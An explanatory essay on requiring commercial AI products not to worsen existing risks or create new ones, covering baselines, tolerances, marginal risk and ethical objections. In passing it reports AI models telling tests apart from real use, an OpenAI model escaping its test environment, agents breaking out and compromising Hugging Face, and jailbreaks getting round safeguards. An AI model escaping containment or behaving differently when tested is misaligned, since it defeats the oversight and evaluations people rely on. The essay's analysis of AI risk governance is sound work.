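# Requiring commercial AI products not to worsen existing risks or create new ones

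## What it means to require that an AI product make no risk worse

A non-aggravation constraint requires that an AI product, for as long as a company offers it, not raise existing risks or create new ones beyond a stated tolerance. A typical product is a chatbot, a program that uses a large AI model to answer whatever people type into it. The firm that sells it charges a monthly subscription and changes it every few weeks, for example by giving it a newer model, a longer memory or a friendlier tone. Under the constraint, the firm may still do this to make money, as long as the chatbot stays within that tolerance. "Non-aggravation constraint" is a descriptive label, not an established legal term, though versions of the idea exist in transport safety and in AI companies' own policies.

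Applying the constraint takes a comparison and a margin. The baseline is the state of affairs with which one compares the product's risk: last month's version, say, or a rival's chatbot, or a world without chatbots. The tolerance is the largest increase over the baseline that still counts as no worsening. Write R(t) for the risk with the chatbot on day t, B for the risk at the baseline and T for the tolerance. The firm complies if

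R(t) − B ≤ T

on every day that the chatbot is on offer. Read strictly, the inequality has to hold for each kind of harm separately, so that fewer scams cannot pay for more suicides. A looser reading adds all the harms together first, and a good deal turns on which reading a regulator picks.

### Goal and constraint

A goal, such as gaining subscribers or making a chatbot faster, lets a company rank its options. A constraint rules out some options before the ranking begins. Suppose engineers have an update that makes the chatbot more agreeable. Subscribers stay longer and revenue rises, but the new version also goes along more readily with users who describe delusions or want to stop taking their medicine. If safety is one goal among several, managers can weigh the extra revenue against the extra harm and decide to ship the update. If safety is a constraint, they cannot ship it if the extra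 harm exceeds the tolerance, however much revenue it would bring. They can rework the update or drop it, and they may choose whichever passing update earns the most.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses both ideas in its safety framework (a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models). Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the targets on the company's safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", and the company publicly grades itself on them. Anthropic makes a firmer promise about its safeguards (measures that lower the likelihood or severity of harm from a product) against people who want help with known types of chemical or biological weapons. It will keep those safeguards at least as robust as they are. This promise constrains the safeguards but not the risk, which could still rise if the model became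 better at chemistry while its filters stayed equally strong.

### A duty that outlasts the release

A release check happens once, when engineers compare the new version with the baseline before the company puts it on sale, whereas a standing duty continues to apply after the release, through every update and even in months when the company changes nothing.

Risk can change during those months without an update because it is not a fixed property of a model. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified period, which changes with the data, computing resources and deployment conditions as well as the model. For example, the chatbot's users may discover and share a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards), or a school may adopt the product, so that the typical user is now fourteen.

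Tests before release can also miss risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities may not be found in time. Long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safety training, according to an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and developers do not foresee all the ways people will talk to their products. The risks are greater when anyone can download the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that as long as jailbreaks still work on a reasoning model like China's DeepSeek-R1, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and outsiders can weaken its protections further by retraining it.

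One remedy is to repeat the check whenever something important changes. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must pass its assessment again after a substantial change, and deployers must report serious incidents in between. The repeat assessment would catch a reckless update, but a jailbreak that spreads among users would come to light through an incident report, after it had hurt somebody.

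Anthropic's policy comes closer to a standing duty. The company promises to report every three to six months on the combined risks of all its publicly deployed models, and to make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes in its safeguards do not significantly increase risk. This wording allows small increases in risk, and larger ones if the attempt fails. The policy also covers only catastrophic risks, which excludes most of what can go wrong when a subscriber uses a chatbot. Other companies promise less. Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A company has to look for new risks after deployment to know whether its product has created any, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Meta was the only company under review that had committed to doing so.

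### Risk, and the ways of counting it

Risk has two parts, the likelihood of harm and its severity, and people often confuse it with hazard. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the example of water on a staircase. The water is a hazard because someone could slip on it. The risk is how likely someone is to slip and how badly the fall would hurt them. A chatbot's knowledge of drug doses is also a hazard, and the risk depends on who asks, what the chatbot answers and what the person does next. To calculate the risk, one multiplies the probability of each harmful outcome by its severity and adds up the results.

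Absolute risk is the total risk a product poses. Marginal risk, which the constraint limits, is the risk with the product minus the risk at the baseline, or R(t) − B in the inequality. It is also easier to estimate. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on context for firm absolute estimates. A comparison can still be meaningful when both risks are uncertain. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate in everyday settings. A firm that replaces an old procedure with an AI system often cannot find out which gave the right answer, because outcomes arrive late or never. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) designed *MARIA*, a method for assessing marginal risk, for this situation.

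Stating an increase in risk as a percentage can mislead. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so if deaths from both rose by 5%, nearly all the additional deaths would be from heart attacks. For that reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, as additional harm.

Ecosystem risk, the total risk from all developers' AI systems, can rise even when every product passes its own test. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes a scenario in which each model appears to add an acceptable amount of risk, but the total becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double that chance, even before the two interact. A company whose baseline already includes its rivals' models could therefore meet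 the requirement every year while ecosystem risk keeps rising.

The tolerance matters as much as the baseline, and companies define it vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a simple reading of "substantial" as any increase that is greater than detectable. That is usable, but it rewards companies for crude testing, since cruder tests can miss larger increases.

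The developer that builds an AI model and the deployer that offers it in a product are often different companies. The developer can then change the model and alter the risk of a tutoring app, even if the app's owner has done nothing. The constraint applies to the app, but the developer may be the only one able to fix the problem. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found no standard way to list such dependencies or to divide responsibility between the companies.

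### Worsening an old risk, creating a new one

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* uses cyberattacks as its example of an existing danger that AI makes worse, and AI systems that go rogue as its example of a new one. Because cyberattacks have a history, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) can use past frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement to estimate the risk without language models, and then estimate how much the models add. There is no such starting point for estimating the risk of losing human control over AI.

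When B is zero, the inequality becomes R(t) ≤ T. Marginal and absolute risk are then the same, and the tolerance alone determines how much risk is allowed. If the tolerance were also zero, a company could never sell anything novel, since nobody can prove that a new kind of harm has no chance of happening. Fry doubts that "risk" is the right word for some AI technologies, because nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of what might go wrong.

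Whether a risk counts as new also depends on how it is described. People received bad medical advice long before AI. Bad advice from a machine that remembers a user's fears and is available at three in the morning could count as a somewhat larger version of the same risk or as a new one. The company has an interest in calling the risk old, because its product is then compared with a baseline above zero.

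### Rules that resemble it

The closest established precedent is a European transport principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The non-aggravation constraint applies this idea to a product's whole commercial life. It is easily confused with four other rules that would treat the same chatbot differently.

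An AI product can meet a requirement not to worsen risks without reducing any of them. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical answers exactly as often as the web searches it replaced would comply, though it would breach a duty to reduce risk.

A fixed ceiling on risk does not depend on how risky an activity already is. American aviation rules put the acceptable probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour, regardless of how safe older aircraft were. Under a ceiling, a company may make a very safe activity several times more dangerous without breaking the law, or make a very dangerous one safer and still exceed the limit.

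British safety law works largely through a third idea, that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The duty-holder must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In HSE's examples, the law does not require spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but it does require spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. ALARP would require a chatbot company to add a cheap and effective safeguard even if its product were already safer than the baseline, whereas the constraint would not. But under ALARP the company could also defend some increase in risk by showing that the burden of preventing it would be grossly disproportionate. Under the constraint, that defence fails once the increase passes the tolerance. Neither rule promises zero harm, and HSE says people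 will sometimes get hurt even when a risk is ALARP.

An outright ban involves no comparison. The EU's AI Act prohibits social scoring, for instance, even if a vendor shows that its scoring system is less harmful than the previous one.

### Three products that strain the definition

A chatbot might give fewer harmful answers per conversation than the websites and forums people consulted before, yet cause more harm in total because it is so convenient that people consult it far more often. Bad health advice is the sort of accident that Williams and colleagues expect to grow with the number of users. HSE's guidance lets assessors express likelihood either as a probability or as a number of cases per year. The choice usually matters little, but here it can determine whether the chatbot passes. Counting per conversation allows total harm to grow as long as people use the chatbot more. Counting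 per year penalises the company for being popular, since a worse chatbot with few users would pass where the better one fails. It is also unclear how many of the additional conversations replaced a visit to the doctor and how many came from people who would otherwise have had no advice.

Companion apps raise a different problem. They simulate a personal relationship, often to give emotional support, and one might make most of its users less lonely but draw a few into a dependence that ends in serious harm. Safety engineers have a principle, "globally at least equivalent", that accepts a greater risk in one place if risks elsewhere fall by at least as much. This principle suits machines better than groups of people, because the users who are harmed are not the ones who benefit. But if the requirement protects each user separately, hardly any product that people find emotionally important could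 meet it, and many human relationships would fail the same standard.

Identifying the few vulnerable users is also hard. Ziosi and colleagues cite a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT gave harmful advice across many separate chats. Testing a single conversation cannot reveal harm that builds up over many. It is not clear that forbidding vulnerable people to use the app would help the company either. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares this to carmakers, who have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even where the contract prohibits it.

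A security tool that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker break in. Bengio and colleagues observe that the same capabilities may serve both sides. The company therefore cannot improve the tool for one without improving it for the other, though it can decide who gets access and when. A newly discovered flaw is dangerous until the software's owner installs a repair, so the tool may well raise risk in its first months and lower it afterwards. Whether R(t) − B is positive then depends on the period counted. It also depends on people the company does not control. A bank with a security team may install repairs within days, while a small clinic may never install them. The tool is plainly a hazard, but it might still leave fewer people harmed. This leaves open whether a company should be able to count other people's repairs in its favour when it cannot make them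 happen.

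## The argument for the requirement and the objections to it

The case for a non-aggravation constraint is moral before it is legal, and it rests on four premises:

1. A seller answers for the risks that its product adds to people who did not accept them.
2. Observers can tell the added risk apart from the risk that people already faced.
3. The developer can foresee the added risk and control it.
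4. Limiting the added risk costs less than the harm that the limit prevents.
5. Therefore the public may require the developer to respect the limit.

Critics have gone after every premise, and some people who accept all four think that the conclusion asks too little.

### Risk without permission

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening bridge and asks the family in the back seat whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family says no. Häggström objects that the heads of AI companies are risking everyone's life and, unlike the driver, have asked almost nobody.

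Nobody could get consent from everyone they put at risk. Hansson (2004) observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if each person could veto any risk, you could stop me driving in your town and I could stop you heating your house with coal. A right against risk therefore has to give way when the probability of harm is small, and Hansson finds nothing in theories of rights that determines how small. The philosopher Robert Nozick had already pointed out that a tradition in which stealing a pin violates the owner's rights has no natural place for a threshold.

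Häggström concedes that giving each person a veto would halt technical progress. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in 2025 he saw no such elections. Without such collective consent, the premise that people must consent to risk is strongest for those who don't use the products, such as a pensioner who loses her savings to a caller with a cloned voice. Subscribers accept some risk by signing up, though few know how much.

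### Finding the added risk

Hansson also gives a reason to doubt that anyone can separate new risk from old. He imagines three chemicals, each of which causes five extra cases of cancer among the thousand people exposed to it. The first causes an otherwise very rare liver cancer, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%, which shows up in statistics, although no one can tell which patients the chemical made ill. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, an increase that cannot be distinguished from random variation.

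Most harms from a chatbot, such as fraud, depression and bad medical decisions, were common before chatbots existed, so even an honest investigator could miss a modest increase in them. A strange new harm would be obvious at once. Hansson's rule of thumb is that epidemiological studies reliably detect relative increases of about 10% or more. For a disease that kills one person in ten, they could therefore miss one extra death per hundred people. The limits of concern that experts most often propose for lethal risks are one in 100,000 and one in a million, so a product could exceed the looser limit a thousandfold without these studies detecting it.

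Harms also have several causes. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, in which nearly 1,400 people died. The levee broke, but weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the deaths, and nobody can say how many the levee's failure caused.

An effect can be knowable even when nobody can detect it. Hansson gives the example of pouring a little hot water into a lake. We know from physics that the lake gets warmer, though no thermometer will register the change. Similarly, engineers can put a thousand questions about drug doses to the old and new versions of a chatbot and count the dangerous answers, without waiting for hospital statistics. So the premise holds for changes in how a product behaves. How much harm follows from the behaviour often remains uncertain, and then it matters a good deal who has the burden of proof.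 Häggström wants developers to demonstrate before release that the risk is small. The AI researcher David Scott Krueger took the same position after an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment. In his view, the company had to show, with very high confidence, that the model had not copied itself elsewhere.

### The product that someone else would sell

A company may answer that its product adds no risk, because the risk would exist without it. Arms exporters reason this way. After Hong Kong's riot police used British tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said the police could have bought it from the US. Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly argues that a model anyone can download adds minimal net risk if it only replicates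 abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

The defence has force because, if only the total risk matters, a company that withdraws its chatbot while three rivals sell an equivalent one protects nobody. MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, holds that every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration. Withdrawal can even do harm. When human rights campaigners pressed the Canadian oil company Talisman to leave a Sudanese venture, it sold its stake to an Indian company that such campaigners found harder to influence.

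The defence that a company's own model adds little risk is weak when the danger is small and grows stronger as the danger increases. Suppose that three companies sell AI models and that any one model, alone, would give a criminal gang a 70% chance of carrying out an attack, independently of the others. With two models the gang's chance is 1 − 0.3², or 91%, and with three it is 97.3%. Each company can truthfully report that its own model adds only 6.3 percentage points. The three reports add up to 18.9 points, so no company accounts for the other 78.4. If each model instead gives the gang a 1% chance, the third adds 0.98 points, almost exactly a third of the 2.97% total.

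This pattern appears in Derek Parfit's example of the harmless torturers, each of whom flips a switch that makes no noticeable difference to a victim who ends up in agony. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) discusses their excuse as the inefficacy argument, which holds that since a single act changes nothing, nobody has an outcome-based reason to refrain. Every torturer can truthfully say this, even though their acts together cause the victim's agony.

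The inconsequence argument, that holding back is pointless because others will sell the dangerous product anyway, is an objection to asking one company to hold back alone. It applies to a company's own policy, which doesn't bind its rivals. It is a much weaker objection to a law that binds every seller, at least where the law applies, because nobody else may sell the product there either.

A company also cannot treat its rivals' next releases as inevitable, because rivals can pause. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI companies are driven partly by the thought "If we don't do it, somebody else will." He thinks they are wrong to assume that nobody can stop the race, since no company could keep up anything like the present pace without huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them. Some companies now want to go slower. Axios' *Labs are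 begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI paused parts of its model development after its agents broke out of their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Even when rivals will not stop, a seller has to show that its product makes no difference. Christensen explains that this requires other suppliers to offer the same goods in the same quantity, at the same time and at the same price. Price matters because a cheaper weapon leaves the buyer money for more weapons, and a cheaper model lets a fraudster send more messages. Buyers normally choose a supplier because it offers something that others do not, so Christensen would presume that the sale makes a difference.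 A company that advertises the best model on the market will find that presumption hard to rebut. The open-weight framework acknowledges that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the existing alternatives.

In some cases the sale really changes nothing. Christensen borrows an example from Victor Tadros, in which a soldier about to murder a villager offers a traveller called Jim some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but Jim surely does wrong if he accepts. Christensen notes that the comparison with companies is imperfect, because Jim intends the death while an exporter may only foresee one. But he suggests that both can be criticised for treating other people's vulnerability as a chance to profit. He prefers the reply that victims suffer an additional harm, an insult, when they reasonably believe that the seller did not care. This reply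 fits tear gas better than chatbots, because the victim of a fraudulent email seldom knows which model wrote it.

Many people at AI companies would reject the comparison with Jim because they believe the total risk is lower than it would be if a more careless rival took their company's place. If they are right, they have a much better defence than inconsequence, but the history is discouraging. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI arose partly from distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and then xAI arose from distrust of OpenAI. Each founder could cite a worse actor, and the result was four competitors. Häggström accepts that this reasoning explains the companies' behaviour but denies that it excuses them.

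### The user did it

It may seem unfair to hold a developer responsible when a customer uses its chatbot to write malware, because the developer cannot read minds and the customer, an adult, chose to create the risk. But the customer's guilt does not rule out fault on the developer's part. A burglar is fully guilty of a break-in, and a locksmith who knowingly sold a lock that any key opens has still done something wrong.

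Expert opinion leans the same way. *Unmitigated? (2026)*, a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, reports a Delphi exercise, in which experts typically revise their ratings after seeing one another's. The experts gave specialised AI developers a mean responsibility score of 4.7 ("primary") for weapons and cyberattacks and 4.0 ("high") for fraud and scams. These ratings record who the experts think ought to act. They do not show whether a developer could have prevented a given attack or whether a court would trace the harm back to it.

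How much a developer can foresee and control varies with the harm. By late 2026, no company can plausibly claim to be surprised that people use chatbots for scams, even if its terms of service forbid it. Control is less consistent and depends on how the company releases its model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. One that publishes a model for download gives up nearly all of these powers, though it still controls the decision to publish. The Knight Institute essay cautions against relying on developers, because filters on a model may remove a hazard without reducing any harm, and the people who know how to prevent a harm often work elsewhere. It recommends that deployers assess the risks of particular uses and that policymakers press both developers and deployers to bring in outside experts. Since developers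 have only partial power over misuse, it would be unfair to demand more of them than that power allows.

### Medicines, and the dangers that new products remove

If a drug cures a serious infection but damages the liver of one patient in fifty thousand, most patients should take it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that slightly raises one risk could be well worth having, and a rule based only on the risk would keep it from people who would gladly accept that risk.

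The comparison with medicines leaves out who gets the benefit. The patient who risks the side effects is also the one who may recover, and the doctor asks for consent first. Hansson contrasts this with a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh its total damage to health, though the neighbours bear all the damage and get a small share of the money. A standard risk-benefit analysis would approve the factory because it adds up everyone's gains and losses. He also describes a gas leak in a chemical plant. The manager can send in a repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 with the repair and 10 with the release. Hansson thinks a rational manager may still refuse to send the repairman because of the danger to him.

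A system of shared risk can be fair if the people exposed to the risk also benefit from the system. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each gets to travel in return. A medical chatbot might meet this standard for its users, but a voice-cloning tool is unlikely to meet it for a pensioner exposed to scams that use cloned voices.

Small acceptable risks also accumulate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of human extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying that 2% to each release separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release.

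Another objection is that the approach favours the status quo. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) criticises the demand that nobody act until the action has been shown to be safe. He argues that the strong form of this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Extensive testing keeps bad drugs from patients but also delays good ones, so some people die waiting. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn coal instead. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people feel losses more strongly than missed gains and assume that nature is kind.

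The non-aggravation constraint avoids the charge of paralysis because it applies to sellers and compares a product with a stated baseline, which leaves sellers many permitted options. The charge of bias is harder to answer. On the strict reading, a product that prevents a thousand deaths from one cause fails if it causes slightly more deaths from another than the constraint allows. The deaths it prevents do not count in its favor because they are part of the baseline. This is a good reason to allow some offsetting, at least between harms to the same people.

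Another objection is the cost of proving that a product is safe. In a guest essay for Newsday, Kevin Frazier of Texas Law imagines a start-up in 2028 whose model spots pancreatic cancer six months earlier than the best radiologists. The model never leaves the lab because a well-meant state law imposes the same bias review on every automated decision system. Frazier does not suggest that the model is dangerous; patients lose it because showing that it is safe costs too much. A requirement not to worsen or create risks would have the same effect if it demanded the same evidence for every product.

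Whether a limit's benefits exceed its costs is an empirical question, and the answers can vary enormously. Sunstein gives the example of a proposal to cut the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from fifty parts per billion to ten. It would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from five lives a year to more than a hundred, which is roughly $40 million or $2 million per life. The estimates varied this much even though scientists have studied arsenic far longer than chatbots.

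Some trade-offs depend on how a system is released. *The Oracle's Gambit (2026)* models the choice between giving a new AI system to everyone at once and giving it to defenders first. Across five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, defenders gain from having a newer model than their attackers, not from both sides having better models. A developer could therefore meet the requirement by giving defenders early access to a tool that would fail it if released to everyone at once.

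### The complaint that it asks too little

An employer could replace its recruiters with an AI system that rejects qualified women exactly as often as the recruiters did, and the seller would comply with the requirement because discrimination had not increased. A rule that starts from present conditions treats them as a fair starting point, even for the people they already harm. Fry argues more generally that risk-based regulation reproduces existing inequalities, because the way officials define and calculate risk reflects a judgement about whose interests matter most.

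A defender can reply that the argument covers only what a seller adds. A duty to reduce existing discrimination may well exist, but it rests on other grounds and falls on employers and governments as well. This partly answers the complaint, but it is less convincing for the hiring system, because the seller's machine now rejects the applicants and the seller earns money from each decision. Christensen distinguishes between gaining from other people's misfortune by easing it, as a funeral director does, and gaining by making it possible. A vendor that sells the old discrimination in a faster form gains in the second way, even though the rate of discrimination stays the same.

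This weakness is more serious for catastrophic risks. Häggström puts the present risk of AI wiping out humanity "well into the realm of double-digit percentages", though others would put it much lower. If he is anywhere near right, keeping the risk at its present level would still leave it terribly high, and only a ceiling on absolute risk would help.

### No unreasonable worsening

The objections do not defeat a weaker rule, that a developer may not worsen a risk unreasonably. This rule would allow an increase if the people who bear it also gain from the product, the benefits (including the removal of older dangers) clearly exceed the harm, and no affordable safeguard would have prevented it. Past increases would count towards the total, so a company could not use the same allowance again at every release. The rule would allow the medicine but probably not the cloned voice. For the cancer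 detector, the company would need only as much evidence as the danger warrants.

A ban on unreasonable worsening of risks is close to what moderate people on both sides already accept. Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that weak forms of the two principles are compatible, since both require regulators to consider the harm of wrongly blocking a product as well as the harm of wrongly allowing one. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, describes weak versions of precaution as ones "to which no reasonable person could object". The drawback of such a weak requirement is that companies and their critics can both endorse it because each expects to decide what is reasonable.

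The original rule set a numerical tolerance, T, so an outsider with good data could in principle check whether a company had exceeded it. "Unreasonable" replaces the number with judgements about benefits, fairness and the price of alternatives, and two honest companies could study the same companion app and disagree about whether its risk is unreasonable. Ziosi and colleagues list one open problem as how developers could apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. This matters because a developer that still finds the risk unacceptable after adding safeguards is supposed to add more, stop offering the model or recall it.

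The qualifier also may blur the difference between a constraint and a goal. If managers may weigh benefits against added harm, they can again weigh the extra revenue from a more agreeable chatbot against the harm to users who stop taking their medicine. The constraint keeps its force only if the company's own revenue does not count as a benefit. Even then, subscribers who like the new version will sincerely say that it has made their lives better, and somebody outside the company will have to decide how much weight to give that.

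## Worse than what? Choosing the baseline

The same chatbot can pass against one baseline and fail against another. Suppose that a new version gives 12 dangerous answers for every thousand questions about medicine doses, and that the tolerance is zero. With invented figures for the alternatives, the results look like this:

| Baseline | Dangerous answers per 1,000 questions | Does the new version pass? |
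|---|---|---|
| No AI (web searches and forums) | 20 | Yes |
| The chatbots of 2023 | 30 | Yes |
| A pharmacist | 2 | No |
| The company's previous version | 10 | No |
| A rival's chatbot | 15 | Yes |

The company could truthfully advertise this version as safer than a web search and safer than its rival, although subscribers got better answers last week.

The strictest baseline for one harm may be lenient for another. Web pages often give poor advice on doses, so a world without AI is an easy standard for a medical chatbot to meet. But they give a would-be terrorist little practical help with growing a pathogen, so for biological weapons a world without AI is about the hardest standard to meet, and a rival's model that answers such questions freely would be the easiest.

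### A world without AI, or the world of 2021

Researchers who estimate cyber risk often start by imagining that attackers have no AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for attacks ranging from phishing to espionage with malware that keeps changing its form. For each scenario, it estimates the risk first without AI and then with every attacker making full use of AI. Both estimates use a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it.

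The difference between the two estimates measures what AI as a whole adds. It doesn't show how much each company adds, so a regulator couldn't use it alone to tell one seller whether its chatbot complies. The simplest solution is to compare a world where that chatbot is the only one with a world that has none. A company could then sell a mediocre medical chatbot wherever the web gives worse advice, but it couldn't sell a model that gives attackers real help, even if ten rivals already did. The company couldn't argue that someone else would sell it anyway, because the baseline leaves out rivals.

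Nobody can observe this baseline any more. An analyst in 2030 who wants to estimate how much fraud there would have been without AI will have to extrapolate from old figures, even though banks, criminals and payment systems will all have changed.

A baseline fixed at a past date at least describes a world that existed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU requirements, uses a 2021 baseline for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the second of three risk tiers if it gives people with basic training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reports that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk without safeguards. The two-year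 difference matters because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so a 2021 baseline for practical purposes excludes chatbots, while a 2023 baseline includes them.

The Forum gives three objections to a fixed baseline. It could handicap a careful developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards, it may be impossible to maintain without standards that bind the whole industry, and it does not adjust for changes in the threats themselves. The last objection is a problem for a standing duty. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, the same answer from the same model may help a terrorist more than it did in 2021. R(t) then rises although the company has changed nothing, and it is unclear whether the company should have to offset the increase.

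A fixed date can also be too lenient, because a product could lose every improvement made since then and still meet the requirement. In the table, a chatbot that now gives 10 dangerous answers could triple that number and still match the chatbots of 2023.

### As good as a person

When an AI system replaces people, their performance is the obvious baseline. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) works through an example in which evaluators score bids for a contract. Two people used to assess each bid, and now one person does so with an AI system. Nobody knows which bid was best, so the comparison relies on substitutes such as how consistent the decisions are. Over 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower with the AI system, which the study interprets as no worse and slightly better. But 0.2% of 200 cases is less than one case,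 so the result supports at most "about the same". Consistency is also a weak stand-in for safety, since two evaluators can agree on the wrong bid every time.

The choice of person to compare the product with matters at least as much. A chatbot that gives worse advice than a pharmacist may give better advice than a worried friend when the pharmacy is closed. A company would naturally choose the friend as the baseline. If the regulator insists on the pharmacist, people who can't reach one may lose the best advice available to them.

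When knowledge is dangerous, a model that matches a human expert is already a problem. One warning sign in OpenAI's second tier for chemical and biological weapons is that a model's help resembles direct contact with a subject expert. A virologist talks to a few colleagues and can notice when a stranger's questions turn sinister, whereas a chatbot could give the same help to any number of strangers at once. A standard of "no worse than a human expert" would allow that unless it also counted how many people the expert could reach.

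OpenAI's framework mixes its baselines. For weapons, it compares the model with the tools of 2021 at one tier and with today's public information and search engines at another. For loss of control, it compares the model with expert humans. Each choice is defensible for its own hazard, but a reader who learns that a model is in tier 2 for both weapons and loss of control can't conclude that the two risks have risen by similar amounts, because they are measured against different baselines.

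### The company's previous version

The company's own earlier model is the easiest baseline to use, because the company has both models and can put the same questions to them. Williams and colleagues cite a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which compared an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier one. This baseline also catches the harm subscribers notice most, which is an update that makes a familiar product worse.

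Using a company's previous version as the baseline treats companies unequally. A company with a reckless first product can release a second that is just as risky, while a careful competitor has to match its own higher standard. Managers may also hesitate to release a safeguard that they might later want to remove, because the safer version would become the new baseline. A company's first product has no previous version, so it needs a different baseline.

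Even when a company tests its new model and the previous one in the same way, whether the new one is worse depends on which risks the company counts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, replaced GPT-5.6 Cyber in 2026. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that in one test the new model stayed within its permitted bounds 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49%, which means it overstepped nearly eighty times less often. But OpenAI also raised the model's cybersecurity risk rating from High to Critical, and researchers used it to build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. By these measures, the new model is much better at staying within its limits but much more dangerous if stolen. OpenAI has added monitoring and at first limited access to selected partners and defenders, which makes theft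 or misuse less likely but no less severe. Comparing the model with its predecessor doesn't show how to weigh these changes against each other.

### Five per cent at a time

A tolerance that looks small for one release can become large over many. Suppose that each release may be up to 5% riskier than the last. After *n* releases, the risk can reach 1.05ⁿ times its starting level. Ten releases give

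1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

or about 63% more risk, although every release passed. The risk can double by the fifteenth release. A company that updates its chatbot every three weeks makes about seventeen releases a year, and 1.05¹⁷ is about 2.3.

The 5% is the increase the rule allows per release, not a forecast, since many updates make a product safer. But the calculation shows that a rule of this kind sets no upper limit on the total added risk. To limit it, a regulator could keep the previous-version baseline but cut the allowance to just under 0.5% per release, which would keep the total increase over ten releases within 5%. Or it could compare every release with the original version and allow no more than a 5% increase in total.

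Gradual increases in risk are also much easier to detect by comparing each version with the original than with the one before it. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 1% of questions, a 5% relative increase raises the rate to 1.05%. By the usual statistical conventions (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real increase), detecting that difference takes over 600,000 test questions per version. After ten such increases, the rate is about 1.63%, and about 5,000 questions per version are enough to distinguish it from the original 1%. A company that only compares neighbouring versions could therefore test honestly every time and never detect the drift.

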